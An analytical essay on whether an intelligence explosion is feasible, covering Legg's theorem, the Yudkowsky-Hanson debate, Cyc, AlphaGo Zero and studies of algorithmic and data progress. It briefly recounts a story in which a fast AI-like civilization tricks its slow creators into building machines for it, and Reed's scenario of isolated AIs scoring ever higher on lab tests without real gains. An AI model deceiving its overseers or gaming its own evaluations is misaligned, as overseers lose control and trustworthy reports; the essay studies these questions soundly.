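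Benthall's claim about the prior is true mostly by definition. A doctor who has studied a hundred diseases can make a better first guess about the next one without examining any new patients. Benthall would count this as using data, but the doctor already has the data. In Yudkowsky's bent-coin case, a learner who noticed that a few machines had bent all the coins likewise needed far fewer flips.

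The last step of the argument assumes that data becomes harder to obtain as a system becomes more intelligent. Benthall lists the recalcitrance of data as unknown and says that the argument is not decisive.

### Incompressible information and Legg's theorem

One way to measure how much information a task involves is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of symbols. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a low complexity, because one line of code can print them. The first million binary digits of π look random, but a short program can calculate them. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no such program, because possible records far outnumber short programs. Fewer than one in 500 strings of that length have a program at least ten bits shorter than the string.

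The coin flips are the purest case of irreducible detail, but in practice it is hard to know whether a large set of facts resembles them or the digits of π. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) explains that no algorithm can compute the complexity of every string, although algorithms can approximate it. When researchers fail to find a short theory behind a set of details, their failure is evidence that none exists, but a better reasoner might still find one.

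In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor. It considers every explanation that a computer program could express, gives the simpler ones more weight, and updates on the evidence by Bayes's rule. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), these explanations cover essentially any natural environment one can conceive. No computer can run the predictor, but Solomonoff later proved that its total error stays below a limit set by the complexity of whatever it is predicting, a theorem restated in *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020).

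In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) asked whether a program that a computer can run could be simple and still nearly as general. He counted a program as able to learn a sequence of digits if it eventually stops making mistakes about the next one. He found that no simple program could be nearly as general, even with unlimited time, memory and data.

For any given predictor, the proof builds an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s that the predictor always gets wrong. Each digit is the opposite of what the predictor predicts from the digits before it. The program that writes this sequence is only slightly longer than the predictor, because it consists of the predictor plus an instruction to reverse its output. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some sequence that is only slightly more complex than the predictor, and a program that can learn every sequence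 up to complexity n must have a complexity of about n.

This looks like a mathematical version of Hanson's view. Legg concluded that no theory of prediction that a computer could follow is both elegant and highly general. He also proved that mathematicians cannot use proofs to identify very powerful predictors beyond some level of complexity, probably around 1,000 bits. He thought that developing general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

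But a small program can still learn a wide range of sequences. Legg also proved that predictors of about the minimum size exist, so some one-megabyte program (8 million bits) can learn every sequence that a slightly smaller program can generate.

A simple method can also learn very complex things. If a random string of a billion digits repeats forever, a short program that looks for repetition will learn it after seeing it a few times. The details come from the data, so the learner does not have to contain them beforehand. A mind that learned this way would end up full of detail, as Hanson says, even though the method that built it was short.

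The theorem is also about the worst case. Legg showed that sequences that require a complex predictor are practically impossible to compute. If a program can produce the nth digit in fewer than 2^n steps, at least from some point on, then one short predictor will learn the sequence. It tries every program up to n bits long and uses the first one that fits the digits so far. Natural processes probably do not produce sequences as hard as those in the theorem, so it gives little reason to think that predicting natural processes requires a complex method.

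But this short predictor is too slow to be useful in practice. After 100 digits, it has to run about 2^101 programs for 2^101 steps each to predict the next digit, or 6 × 10^60 steps in total. At 10^18 steps per second, that would take a computer 2 × 10^35 years. A practical predictor needs shortcuts, and finding good ones may take a great deal of costly detail even if the general method is simple.

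### The cost of information and the cost of search

Missing information and difficult search are separate obstacles. If someone flips a coin in another room, you can't work out the result by thinking, but you can go and look. An eavesdropper who intercepts a long coded message often has enough information to identify the key, because only one key turns the message into readable text. But if the key has 128 bits, there are about 3 × 10^38 keys to try. Of Hanson's five fields, the molecules in a liter of air are mainly a problem of missing information, while codes are mainly a problem of search.

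*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that the standard measures of information, including Kolmogorov complexity, assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out the best move in every Go position from the rules alone. Real observers have limited computing power, so a calculation can give them useful new information. This is how AlphaGo Zero could learn so much by playing against itself. More thinking can therefore replace more information when the answer follows from what a system knows, but the thinking may take a lot of computing power.

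The Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten argued in January 2018 that the returns to such thinking may be too small for an explosion. In a post for CITP, the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, he noted that the ratings of chess programs had risen in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. Suppose designing machines is like chess, so that the speed of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence:

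dI/dt = log I

Intelligence then grows roughly as T log T, where T is time. This is less bleak than Yudkowsky's "fizzle", in which improvement stops after about one round, but it is barely faster than linear growth. Between T = 100 and T = 1,000, intelligence rises 15-fold, compared with tenfold under linear growth. Felten grants that nobody knows whether machine design is like chess, but he finds the similarity very plausible and thinks people who expect an explosion have to explain why machine design would be different.

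Part of the diminishing return comes from the Elo scale that chess ratings use. The conclusion also depends on Felten's assumption that skill determines how many units of intelligence a designer adds per year. But engineers usually improve chips and software by percentages. A trick that makes a program 10% faster saves more time on a slow program than on a fast one. If the logarithm of intelligence sets the percentage gain instead, the equation becomes dI/dt = I log I. The table uses natural logarithms and starts both versions at I = 2.7.

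| Time | Logarithm sets the gain in units | Logarithm sets the gain in percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 3.9 | 15 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 530 million |

The returns to thinking are logarithmic in both columns, but growth is almost linear in one and explosive in the other. In practice, percentage gains would probably shrink as the easy improvements ran out, and β in the Jones equation measures this shrinkage. We can't infer from the chess record how fast the gains would shrink in AI research.

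### How little data an ideal reasoner needs

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from given data, but thinks it is far too high to matter. One bit of evidence, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question, can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. Picking out one theory among 100 million therefore takes at least 27 bits, and being 99% sure of it takes about 34. Even a small photograph contains millions of bits. Yudkowsky infers in *Einstein's Arrogance* that scientists need most of their evidence to find the right hypothesis, and only a little more to confirm it.

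*That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Yudkowsky, imagines what good reasoners could do with so little data. In a world where the average person has an IQ of 140, stars begin to flicker, transmitting one bit per second. After a month and a half, people have received about 4.2 million bits, which turn out to be a picture. They spend the next ten years analyzing it. When a second picture arrives, one of their two leading theories about the senders' universe fits it well. They have to correct the physics after the third, and by the fifth they can predict almost exactly what they will see.

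The senders are slow and not very intelligent, and they don't realize how much they have revealed. People on Earth eventually learn enough to trick the senders' laboratories into building tiny machines for them. The last part takes half a billion years on Earth but only three days for the senders. In the story, humanity represents an AI and the senders represent us.

Yudkowsky adds that a superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. It might still prefer Newton's theory, but it would also be considering Einstein's.

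Yudkowsky's historical example, in *Einstein's Speed* (2008), is how Einstein found general relativity. Einstein thought nobody in a closed room should be able to tell how fast the room is moving, and he later extended the idea to acceleration. He also knew that an object's weight is exactly proportional to its resistance to being pushed. He spent several years learning the mathematics of curved space, then looked for the simplest theory with the properties he wanted. The theory he found explained a small shift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's could not. According to Yudkowsky, Einstein used that shift only to check his theory.

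Other physicists might have reached Einstein's equations only after decades of measuring starlight near the sun and flying atomic clocks in airplanes. Yudkowsky thinks Einstein got there sooner because he treated the known laws of physics as data about what physical laws are like, which left few candidates for the next one. This is a good answer to Benthall's claim about the prior, since a reasoner can use evidence from other subjects to improve its starting assumptions.

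One success is weak evidence about how often reasoning from little data works. Einstein also spent over a year on a wrong approach, so his path was less direct than Yudkowsky describes. Yudkowsky himself warns that people remember the scientists who found the answer first with the least evidence, and that many others have reasoned from their armchairs and been wrong. For everyday life, he advises getting every scrap of evidence you can.

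A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the apple claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). The first few frames would reveal a lot, such as that solid objects exist in three dimensions, but frame 2,001 would add almost nothing to the first 2,000. Most of the bits in a picture repeat information in other bits or have nothing to do with gravity.

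Two apples half a meter apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. On video, both apples fall straight down at the same rate, which looks like evidence that they do not attract each other. To measure such a force in the 18th century, Henry Cavendish needed a very sensitive balance, a 160-kilogram ball and a cage to keep out the wind. The pictures of an apple and some grass in titotal's article are computer graphics, made without any code for relativity or even Newton's law, so a machine that deduced relativity from them would be wrong about the program that produced them.

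By Bayes's rule, if two theories predict the frames equally well, seeing the frames doesn't change their relative odds. Further thought can show that one theory is simpler, or that the two make different predictions about Mercury's orbit, but someone then has to observe the orbit. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's literal claim, which was only that relativity would be under consideration. But a theory that is one of countless candidates is of little use for building anything.

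A real AI would start with far more than three frames. It could read centuries of astronomical records and most published science, but some of the data it needs may not exist yet. Nobody knows how much of the knowledge it needs could be deduced from what people have already written down.

### Experiments as a limit on fast thinkers

A mind that thinks very fast may still have to wait for physical experiments and observations. Yudkowsky considers this objection in his 2013 paper and finds that it applies to some fields much more than others. Particle physicists wait for accelerators, and astronomers wait for time on telescopes, so astronomers who thought twice as fast might make little extra progress. In pure mathematics, by contrast, progress depends almost entirely on how fast people think.

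Most laboratories close at night while researchers sleep, although telescopes and accelerators run on tight schedules. Yudkowsky infers that a shortage of thinking holds back most fields more than a shortage of equipment does. If equipment became the main obstacle, an AI would put its resources into better equipment. But building instruments takes much longer than writing software, so it could slow the whole process, as delayed neutrons slowed the chain reaction in Fermi's pile.

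He argues in response that an AI might find a quick way around the obstacle by thinking alone. His example was predicting the shape into which a protein folds. An AI that could do this might design useful proteins and order them from laboratories, some of which delivered within 72 hours. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since largely solved the prediction problem. Better thinking did replace many new experiments in this case, but AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

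Yudkowsky prefers to picture the AI as a whole civilization locked in a box with a slow internet connection, using every bit of data it gets and looking for faster ways to act. To a mind a million times faster than ours, a 72-hour delivery would feel like about 8,000 years. It could plan each experiment extremely well, but if each one required a delivery and depended on the result of the last, it could run only about 120 a year.

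Loosemore and Goertzel (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, doubt that slow experiments would stop an AI from becoming 100 or 1,000 times as capable as a person. They argue that some experiments are slow only because nobody has thought of a faster way to get the same information. Instead of waiting for a silicon crystal to grow, for instance, an AI might run several tiny experiments. They also point out that companies complain that good scientists are scarce and expensive, but rarely that experiments take too long. They think it would be a strange coincidence if research had reached the limits of both the supply of scientists and the speed of experiments at the same time, and they are confident that if there were twice as many scientists, some would find ways to speed up experiments.

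This is a good argument that more intelligence would help at first, but a much weaker one for a thousandfold gain. If experiments take 20% of a research project's time, making the project 1,000 times as fast would require cutting the experiment time to 1/200 of what it was, even if the thinking took no time. Loosemore and Goertzel admit that nobody can know in advance how far clever design could shorten experiments. AI research depends less on slow physical processes because most of its experiments run on computers, but the supply of chips can become the limit.

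Skill also depends on feedback. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017) describes human expertise as a large stock of learned patterns that let an expert see at once what matters. A firefighting officer once ordered his crew out of a house just before the floor collapsed. He did not know there was a fire in the basement, but the room was too hot and too quiet for the kitchen fire he thought he was fighting.

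People learn such patterns by acting and finding out whether they were right. Weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters become experts, while clinical psychologists, stockbrokers and parole officers often do little better than beginners because they get poor feedback. An AI could practice far more than any person in a field such as chess, where a computer can check the result. Extra practice would help it less where feedback is slow or unclear.

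Some predictions also become exponentially harder as they reach further ahead. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, making the measurements ten times as precise extends the forecast by less than a week. Sotala accepts that such limits are real, but sees no reason to think that people are close to them. An AI might predict much better than we do, and he does not rule out that it could learn to do so quickly.

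### What language models store and how much they learn from each example

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information language models can hold by training them on random data, which contain no patterns to learn. The models memorized more data until they reached a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter, where a parameter is one of the numbers adjusted during training. When models trained on ordinary text reached their capacity, they began to memorize less of each example and rely more on general patterns.

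*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) cites an earlier estimate, from tests with invented biographies, that a model can store about 2 bits per parameter. In a similar test in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), the facts about each invented person, apart from the name, amount to about 47.6 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters could store the facts about some 42 million such people.

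*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested whether newer models store facts more efficiently. Reasoning skills do take up less and less space. By one estimate, the ability developers can fit into each parameter doubles about every three and a half months. But nobody can deduce the year an obscure museum opened. Even if we know it was in the last 500 years, the exact year takes another 9 bits to specify.

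Li wrote 1,400 questions about facts of this kind, from well known to very obscure, and tested 93 models of known size on them, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. If facts had become as compressible as reasoning, scores for models of a given size should have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. The estimated rise was 1.6 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

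This is the clearest measurement so far of something like irreducible detail in AI. Better methods let a small model reason as well as a much larger old one, but not know as many obscure facts. The result is partly due to the test's design, because Li left out questions that a model could answer by reasoning. The test also measures how large a model must be to store facts, which is a small problem for an AI that can look them up. An intelligence explosion would depend more on the resources needed to discover new ones, and most obscure facts about museums would not help an AI improve itself.

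Sample efficiency, how much a learner gets out of each example, bears more directly on whether thinking can replace data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) examines how well a language model could do with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing power. The researchers trained larger models, repeated the same text many times, did more to keep the models from learning quirks of that text, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. With 200 million tokens (pieces of words), this combination did as well as their standard method would with about five times as much text. In a test on mathematical text, their methods needed 17.5 times less data.

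A single model trained to imitate the group, at an eighth of its total size, kept 83% of the gain from averaging, so most of the benefit doesn't require running all the models. Computing power can therefore replace a good deal of data without making the resulting model much more expensive to use.

Yet the estimate of a fivefold saving already assumes unlimited computing power, so extra chips would not make it much larger, and further savings would require better methods. OODA Loop's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026) summarizes a small-scale study in which better collections of text contributed more than better models to progress in this first stage of training from 2019 to 2025. A fivefold saving is worth a little over two doublings of the data supply. To keep an explosion going by this route, each generation of AI would have to find new savings of similar size.

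## Has AI advanced through general methods or accumulated details?

AI has changed enough since 2008 that we can test some of what Yudkowsky and Hanson expected. If Yudkowsky was right, most of the progress should have come from a few design changes that each help with almost every task. If Hanson was right, it should have come mostly from thousands of small improvements that each help with some tasks, along with more stored knowledge and computing power.

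*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, collects what the two men said about this in their debate. Yudkowsky guessed that about ten insights separated the AI of the time from human level, and perhaps only one or two important ones. He thought a mind about as smart as a person could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe one from 1996. Hanson accepted that large insights exist, but he expected the sizes of insights to follow something like a power law, with many small ones and few large ones.

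### Cyc

Cyc is a database of common sense that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984. Lenat had previously written EURISKO, a program that devised its own rules of thumb. It twice won a tournament for designing fleets in a science-fiction game, but then stopped producing new ideas. Lenat concluded that AIs learn slowly because they have so little knowledge. His team planned to write down everyday knowledge by hand, as logical statements such as "Bob works as an engineer", until Cyc had enough to read and learn for itself.

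Yudkowsky admired EURISKO and thought Lenat was wasting his time on Cyc. Hanson defended Cyc in 2008. He took Lenat's experience as a sign that architecture is overrated and praised Cyc's "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration". He expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge, whatever their own design, if knowledge mattered nearly as much as Lenat thought. He also expected programs that could use Cyc to arrive well before programs that could learn from ordinary writing, because Cyc's statements are much more orderly.

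Both expectations failed. Language models learned from ordinary writing, without Cyc. Liu's *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, reports that it took 40 years, $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work to produce 30 million rules, with no evidence of general intelligence at the end. That is nearly $7 per rule, and about 15,000 rules per person-year.

This is strong evidence against collecting knowledge by hand, but much weaker evidence against the idea that an AI needs to know a great deal. By 2011 Hanson allowed that Lenat might have collected too little content or the wrong content, or put it in the wrong format. Some researchers still want something like Cyc. Chaudhri, Baru and 30 colleagues (2025) write in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* that the goal of a comprehensive knowledge resource persists.

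Yudkowsky himself thought Cyc failed because its words meant nothing to it. He proposed replacing every English name in an AI with a random symbol and seeing what the AI could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well, while Cyc might only be able to count. But language models also work with arbitrary symbols. Their software turns each piece of a word into a number, and if the developers shuffled all the numbers before training, the model would learn just as much. Meaningless symbols alone therefore don't explain Cyc's failure. A language model learns how words relate from billions of examples of their use, whereas Cyc had only the relations its staff entered.

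### AlphaGo Zero

The first version of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, learned from the games of human experts. It had one neural network that proposed moves and another that judged positions, and both guided a search through possible continuations. AlphaGo Zero, the self-taught version from 2017, had a single network and was stronger than every earlier version.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side, because DeepMind had built a better program by discarding everything people knew about Go. As he understood Hanson, such accumulated knowledge was supposed to prevent rapid gains. Hanson also expected AI companies to depend on parts developed by many other firms, but DeepMind had needed little from anyone else. Yudkowsky thought that if others could not copy the program, it was because they lacked Google's specialized chips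 or DeepMind's skill in using existing ideas.

Yudkowsky was also struck by how quickly Go programs improved. Within about two years, they went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, without any program redesigning itself. He admitted that he would have lost money betting against such fast progress. Because the result was more extreme than his theory had led him to expect, it supports the theory less than a successful prediction would have.

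Hanson replied that computer science has always produced simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks. Computers sort lists faster than any person, and linear regression often predicts better than experts. He considered AlphaGo Zero one more such tool. He had claimed only that a few simple tools would not be enough to do most of the work in an economy, not that the last one had been found. Programmers have many powerful tools and still solve most problems by combining them in complicated ways.

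The two men were therefore arguing about breadth. Success at Go, where the rules are exact and practice is easy to generate, is poor evidence about broader problems. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a video game in which players cannot see the whole map, had to start by learning from human games.

Hanson agreed that both views were hard to disprove, but he said the best evidence would be how complex the most capable broad systems turn out to be. One reader of the exchange similarly suggested checking whether AI systems would keep gaining abilities without becoming more complicated.

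### Language models

Language models are now the broadest AI systems, so they are the natural place to apply Hanson's test. A language model first learns by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. Nearly all use variations of one design, the Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. It lets the model compare each word directly with the words before it. The same design works for translation, programming and medical questions, and developers also use it for images and speech.

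The program that defines a Transformer is short, but a trained model contains a great deal of detail. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, a model with a trillion parameters could memorize about 450 gigabytes. A finished model is as full of detail as Hanson expected, but its designers did not have to write that detail, which fits Yudkowsky's view much better.

Yudkowsky later said that GPT-3, an early large language model, had a simpler architecture and broader abilities than even he had argued for. He recalled telling Hanson that humans design cars without having a special part of the brain for it. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports that a search of the published debate did not find this argument. Yudkowsky did say in the debate that an AI able to do human-level research in biology would probably be able to learn many other jobs. But this is a prediction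 about broad abilities, which a very complicated system could also have.

Hanson's record here is worse, because he called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Yet he was right that human knowledge would matter. Developers train language models on a large share of everything people have written, and they work hard on choosing the text. The reviewer notes that Google's paper on its PaLM 2 model lists 18 people who worked on data, more than it lists for architecture.

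In 2017, Yudkowsky considered the possibility that the world contains a great many hard-to-discover facts, which people have gathered over centuries. He wrote that Hanson's side would also have to assume that AIs cannot absorb those facts quickly through a good architecture in order to rule out rapid gains. He proposed writing this assumption down and watching for evidence against it. Language models have since provided such evidence, because they take in more text during a few months of training than anyone could read in a lifetime. But people had already written that knowledge down, and absorbing it quickly is different from discovering it.

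### A few large changes or many small ones

Researchers have also tried to measure where the gains came from. They usually measure algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computing a model needs to reach a given level of performance. In 2024 Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues estimated from hundreds of language models that the computing needed for the same performance had fallen about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

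Other estimates give a similar pace. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post, compares three of them, in which the computing needed halves every 8, 6 and 7.5 months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 6-month figure comes from a guess by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the 7.5-month figure comes from the prices companies charge for running open models, not the cost of training them.

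Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the individual changes behind the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern Transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computing it needed. Most of the changes saved less than half of the computing, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch to the Transformer itself, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an older type of network, but the changes together gave only 7.9-fold. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each word, might double this. Adding generous estimates for better training text and better ways of splitting it into tokens brought the total to about 76-fold, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

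Much of the missing gain appeared when the researchers trained models of different sizes. The older network was an LSTM, which reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory. It needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The researchers extended these trends to the much larger training runs of 2023 and obtained the following breakdown.

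| Change | Reduction in computing, at 2023 scale | Number of halvings |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352-fold | 8.5 |
| A better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7-fold | 1.9 |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6-fold | 1.4 |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 11.7 |

The second change was a better way to divide a fixed computing budget between model size and training text. An influential rule from 2020 favored larger models too strongly, and DeepMind researchers corrected it in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla. Tadepalli gives this as an example of an easy gain that AI research has already used up.

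One design change therefore accounts for 72% of the halvings. This seems to clearly support Yudkowsky's view. Hanson told AI Impacts that examples like this, of large, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, could change his view of intelligence. He could answer that a power law allows for an occasional insight this large. But if a single insight contributes six times as many halvings as all the small changes together, most of the value does not come from the small changes.

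The breakdown depends on a long extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of leading models in 2023. Researchers have also tuned Transformers far more than large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might have done better. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two trends by 25% in either direction, the two largest changes still made up most of the gain. The total is less certain, and the estimate of 22,000 is 6.5 times as large. But that estimate may be too high. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that larger training runs and better algorithms had arrived together, and that separating their effects properly might cut the estimate about tenfold.

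### Gains that need more computing power

The Transformer's growing advantage complicates Yudkowsky's win. Suppose a new design needs less computing than the old one, and its advantage doubles whenever training runs become ten times as large. The computing used in notable training runs has grown about 4.1-fold a year, or tenfold about every 20 months. At that rate, efficiency measured against the old design would double about every 20 months, even if nobody invented anything else.

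Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern in their own data. Efficiency appeared to grow by about 63% a year when they compared modern mixture-of-experts models with an LSTM, but the advantage stayed at about twofold when they compared the same models with an ordinary Transformer. The 63% figure therefore depends partly on how fast companies buy chips, not only on how fast researchers make discoveries.

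This matters for a software intelligence explosion, which by definition happens with a fixed stock of chips. Algorithms that improve only as training runs grow would stop improving once the runs stopped growing. For training runs of 10^16 operations, which are very small by current standards, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that progress since 2012 may have raised efficiency only about 20-fold. Moore's law, the steady improvement of chips, improves them about 32-fold in ten years. The growth models that use past efficiency gains to estimate the return to research may therefore overstate what AI researchers could achieve with the chips they already have. Forethought had lowered its estimate for a similar reason.

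Discovery may also become harder. If the next important design outperforms existing ones only in large experiments, a laboratory could test it in a small one and discard it. An AI could generate thousands of promising ideas a day and still need a large training run to recognize the best of them.

On the other hand, the training needed to match older models has continued to fall. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Larger training runs do not directly explain this, because the target stayed the same. Large experiments may still have helped researchers find the improvements, and better training text may account for a good part of the gain.

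### Better data

Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that a large fraction of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Millidge thinks few new algorithms had a massive impact in the three years or so before he wrote. The main exceptions were reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, and a training stage added between the long first stage and the last one. Both depend on carefully chosen data. He believes better data mattered far more than most other changes, such as improved optimizers, but his evidence is mostly his own experience in the field.

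Anson Ho partly agrees. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he writes that developers can reduce the computing power they need through better algorithms or better data, and that "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer for the two together. Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress by subtracting the contribution of computing power from total progress, so their estimates cannot show how much of the remainder came from data.

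In the small-scale study *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han measured the effects of better models and better data separately and found that data accounted for more of the progress. For models, they followed openly published recipes from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo-2, including all the changes to optimizers, activation functions and other components in between. For data, they started with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that enough Reddit users had liked. By 2025 researchers had collections such as UltraFineWeb, which draws on the whole web and uses a trained classifier to pick the pages that will help a model most. Patel and Han warn that it would be naive to conclude from this that data engineering drove most AI progress in those years.

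The two studies cover different periods, so this result need not contradict the finding that one architecture produced most of the gains. Gundlach and colleagues start in 2012 with an LSTM, so their total includes the switch to the Transformer. Patel and Han start in 2019, after that switch. Both found that later changes to the model helped less. In the scaling experiments, an old-style Transformer and a modern one improved with scale at nearly the same rate. Both results fit a history in which one very large design change in 2017 was followed by years when better training text mattered more than further design changes.

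They do disagree about how much data can contribute. Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments with different datasets. They estimate a gain of at most threefold, based on a 2024 comparison in which most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another. But the creators of one new collection in that comparison claimed a tenfold gain. The difference between datasets is hard to measure because the standard test of a language model is how well it predicts text, and the score depends on the text chosen.

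Better data can come from work on individual examples or from general methods. Companies pay experts to write solutions or build practice tasks, and this costly, piecemeal improvement seems to fit Hanson's view. But the classifier behind UltraFineWeb is a general method. Nobody had to judge the web pages one at a time, and a better classifier would improve the whole collection at once. If AI progress comes mainly from data, what that implies for an intelligence explosion depends on how much of the progress came from such methods and how much from people's work on individual examples.

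### Scoring the predictions

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* uses only the 2013 collection of the debate, about 700 pages, to avoid picking out especially good or bad predictions. It covers questions on which strong evidence had arrived by 2023. For each, it assesses whose followers would have been more surprised by what happened.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Reviewer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
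| Was Cyc promising? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Would AI or brain emulation come first? | AI | Emulation, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, though both were very unsure |
| Could AIs easily share what they had learned? | No | Yes, as designs became more alike | Hanson |
| Would improvements to one AI help others? | Hardly | Yes | Hanson |
| Did algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
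| Could a good design do without human knowledge? | Largely | No | Unclear |
| Would progress need few insights or many? | Few | Many | Hanson, on one reading |

The reviewer concluded that Hanson had done a little better, and that reasonable weightings could give anything from a tie to a large lead for Hanson. The reviewer also favored Hanson's reliance on economic ideas that had already yielded successful predictions. Yudkowsky had inferred from skulls and human evolution that computing power would matter little, and that prediction has held up poorly.

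Many readers disagreed with the verdicts, most of all on sharing. The reviewer had pointed out that developers can average the weights of two related image models and get a sensible mixture. Readers replied that this usually requires models with a common starting point, and that companies mostly train new language models from scratch. Developers can't simply copy a fact from one such model to another. Others answered that a model can learn from another's output, and that researchers had connected vision models to language models fairly cheaply. The reviewer also counts sharing knowledge and sharing improvements as separate questions, despite noting that they mirror each other, so Hanson's lead comes partly from counting one disagreement twice.

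One reader asked whether sending modern chips back to 2008, without any modern research, would help more than sending back the paper that introduced the Transformer without the chips. The reader thought the paper would help more. The reviewer replied that deep learning took off in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network that used known methods but could be much larger because it ran on graphics chips. Between 2012 and 2020, image-recognition algorithms became about 44 times as efficient, while the computation used in the largest training runs grew more than 10,000-fold.

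The scaling experiments suggest that the Transformer and faster chips would each have helped much less without the other. On the computers of 2008, the Transformer would have had only a small advantage over older networks. Researchers using an LSTM on the chips of 2023 would have needed thousands of times as much computing to match the models that companies actually built. Because each input multiplied the other's value, the progress can't be divided into separate shares for each.

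One reader thought that only a few questions had clear answers by 2023. This reader favored Yudkowsky on how soon powerful AI would arrive and how general its architecture would be, and Hanson on the importance of computing power and massive investment and on whether large projects would sell their output to the world instead of working in secret. This is fairer than naming an overall winner. Another reader said that if people still dispute how a prediction turned out after its time has passed, it may have been no better than astrology. This applies especially to the question of whether AI progress depends on few insights or many. The reviewer cited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through hundreds of small changes. But a critic thought most of the difference came from more computing power, and expected others to match GPT-4 soon with a very simple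 program.

### Whether "architecture against content" still divides the question

The contrast between architecture and content made sense when the alternatives were a clever program and a large database. It fits language models badly because each word now covers things that behave differently. "Architecture" can mean a system's learning method, which in a language model is short and general, or the way the finished system organizes its knowledge, which is complicated and acquired in training. "Content" can mean rules that people write for a machine, text that people wrote for each other, or what the machine learns from that text. The contrast also leaves out computing power, which the largest architectural gain on record depended on.

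The cost of each new detail, and how fast that cost falls as AI improves, matters more than whether past advances came from general methods or accumulated details. In the small model of costly details, intelligence exploded only if this cost fell faster than the number of details needed rose. Entering a single rule into Cyc cost almost $7. Once machines could learn from ordinary text, the cost of giving them a fact that someone had already written down fell to almost nothing. This drop came from a general method, as Yudkowsky would have expected. But people had spent centuries finding and recording those facts, and AI can take advantage of that work only once. To keep an explosion going, AI would also have to make it much cheaper to discover things that nobody has written down.

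## Does skill at AI research carry over to other work?

AI could become extremely good at AI research and remain mediocre at most other jobs. The growth models are about whether AI research can speed itself up, but most of what people hope for or fear from an intelligence explosion would happen in other fields, such as medicine, industry and war. If each field has its own costly details that an AI can learn only by doing the work, an explosion in AI research might change the rest of the world slowly.

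### The argument from practice

Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, imagines a data center full of AI researchers, largely cut off from the economy. He doubts they would work out how to cure Alzheimer's disease, design a killer drone the size of a mosquito or manage a very large company. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed expects the isolated AIs to score ever higher on the laboratory's tests without getting much better at anything outside the laboratory.

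Reed starts from the claim that skill needs practice. He points out that an AI model can outscore law graduates on the bar exam while being far from able to practice law, and can still lose at tic-tac-toe. If models were acquiring one general ability, their skills should have risen together. He concludes that models get good at what they have had the chance to practice.

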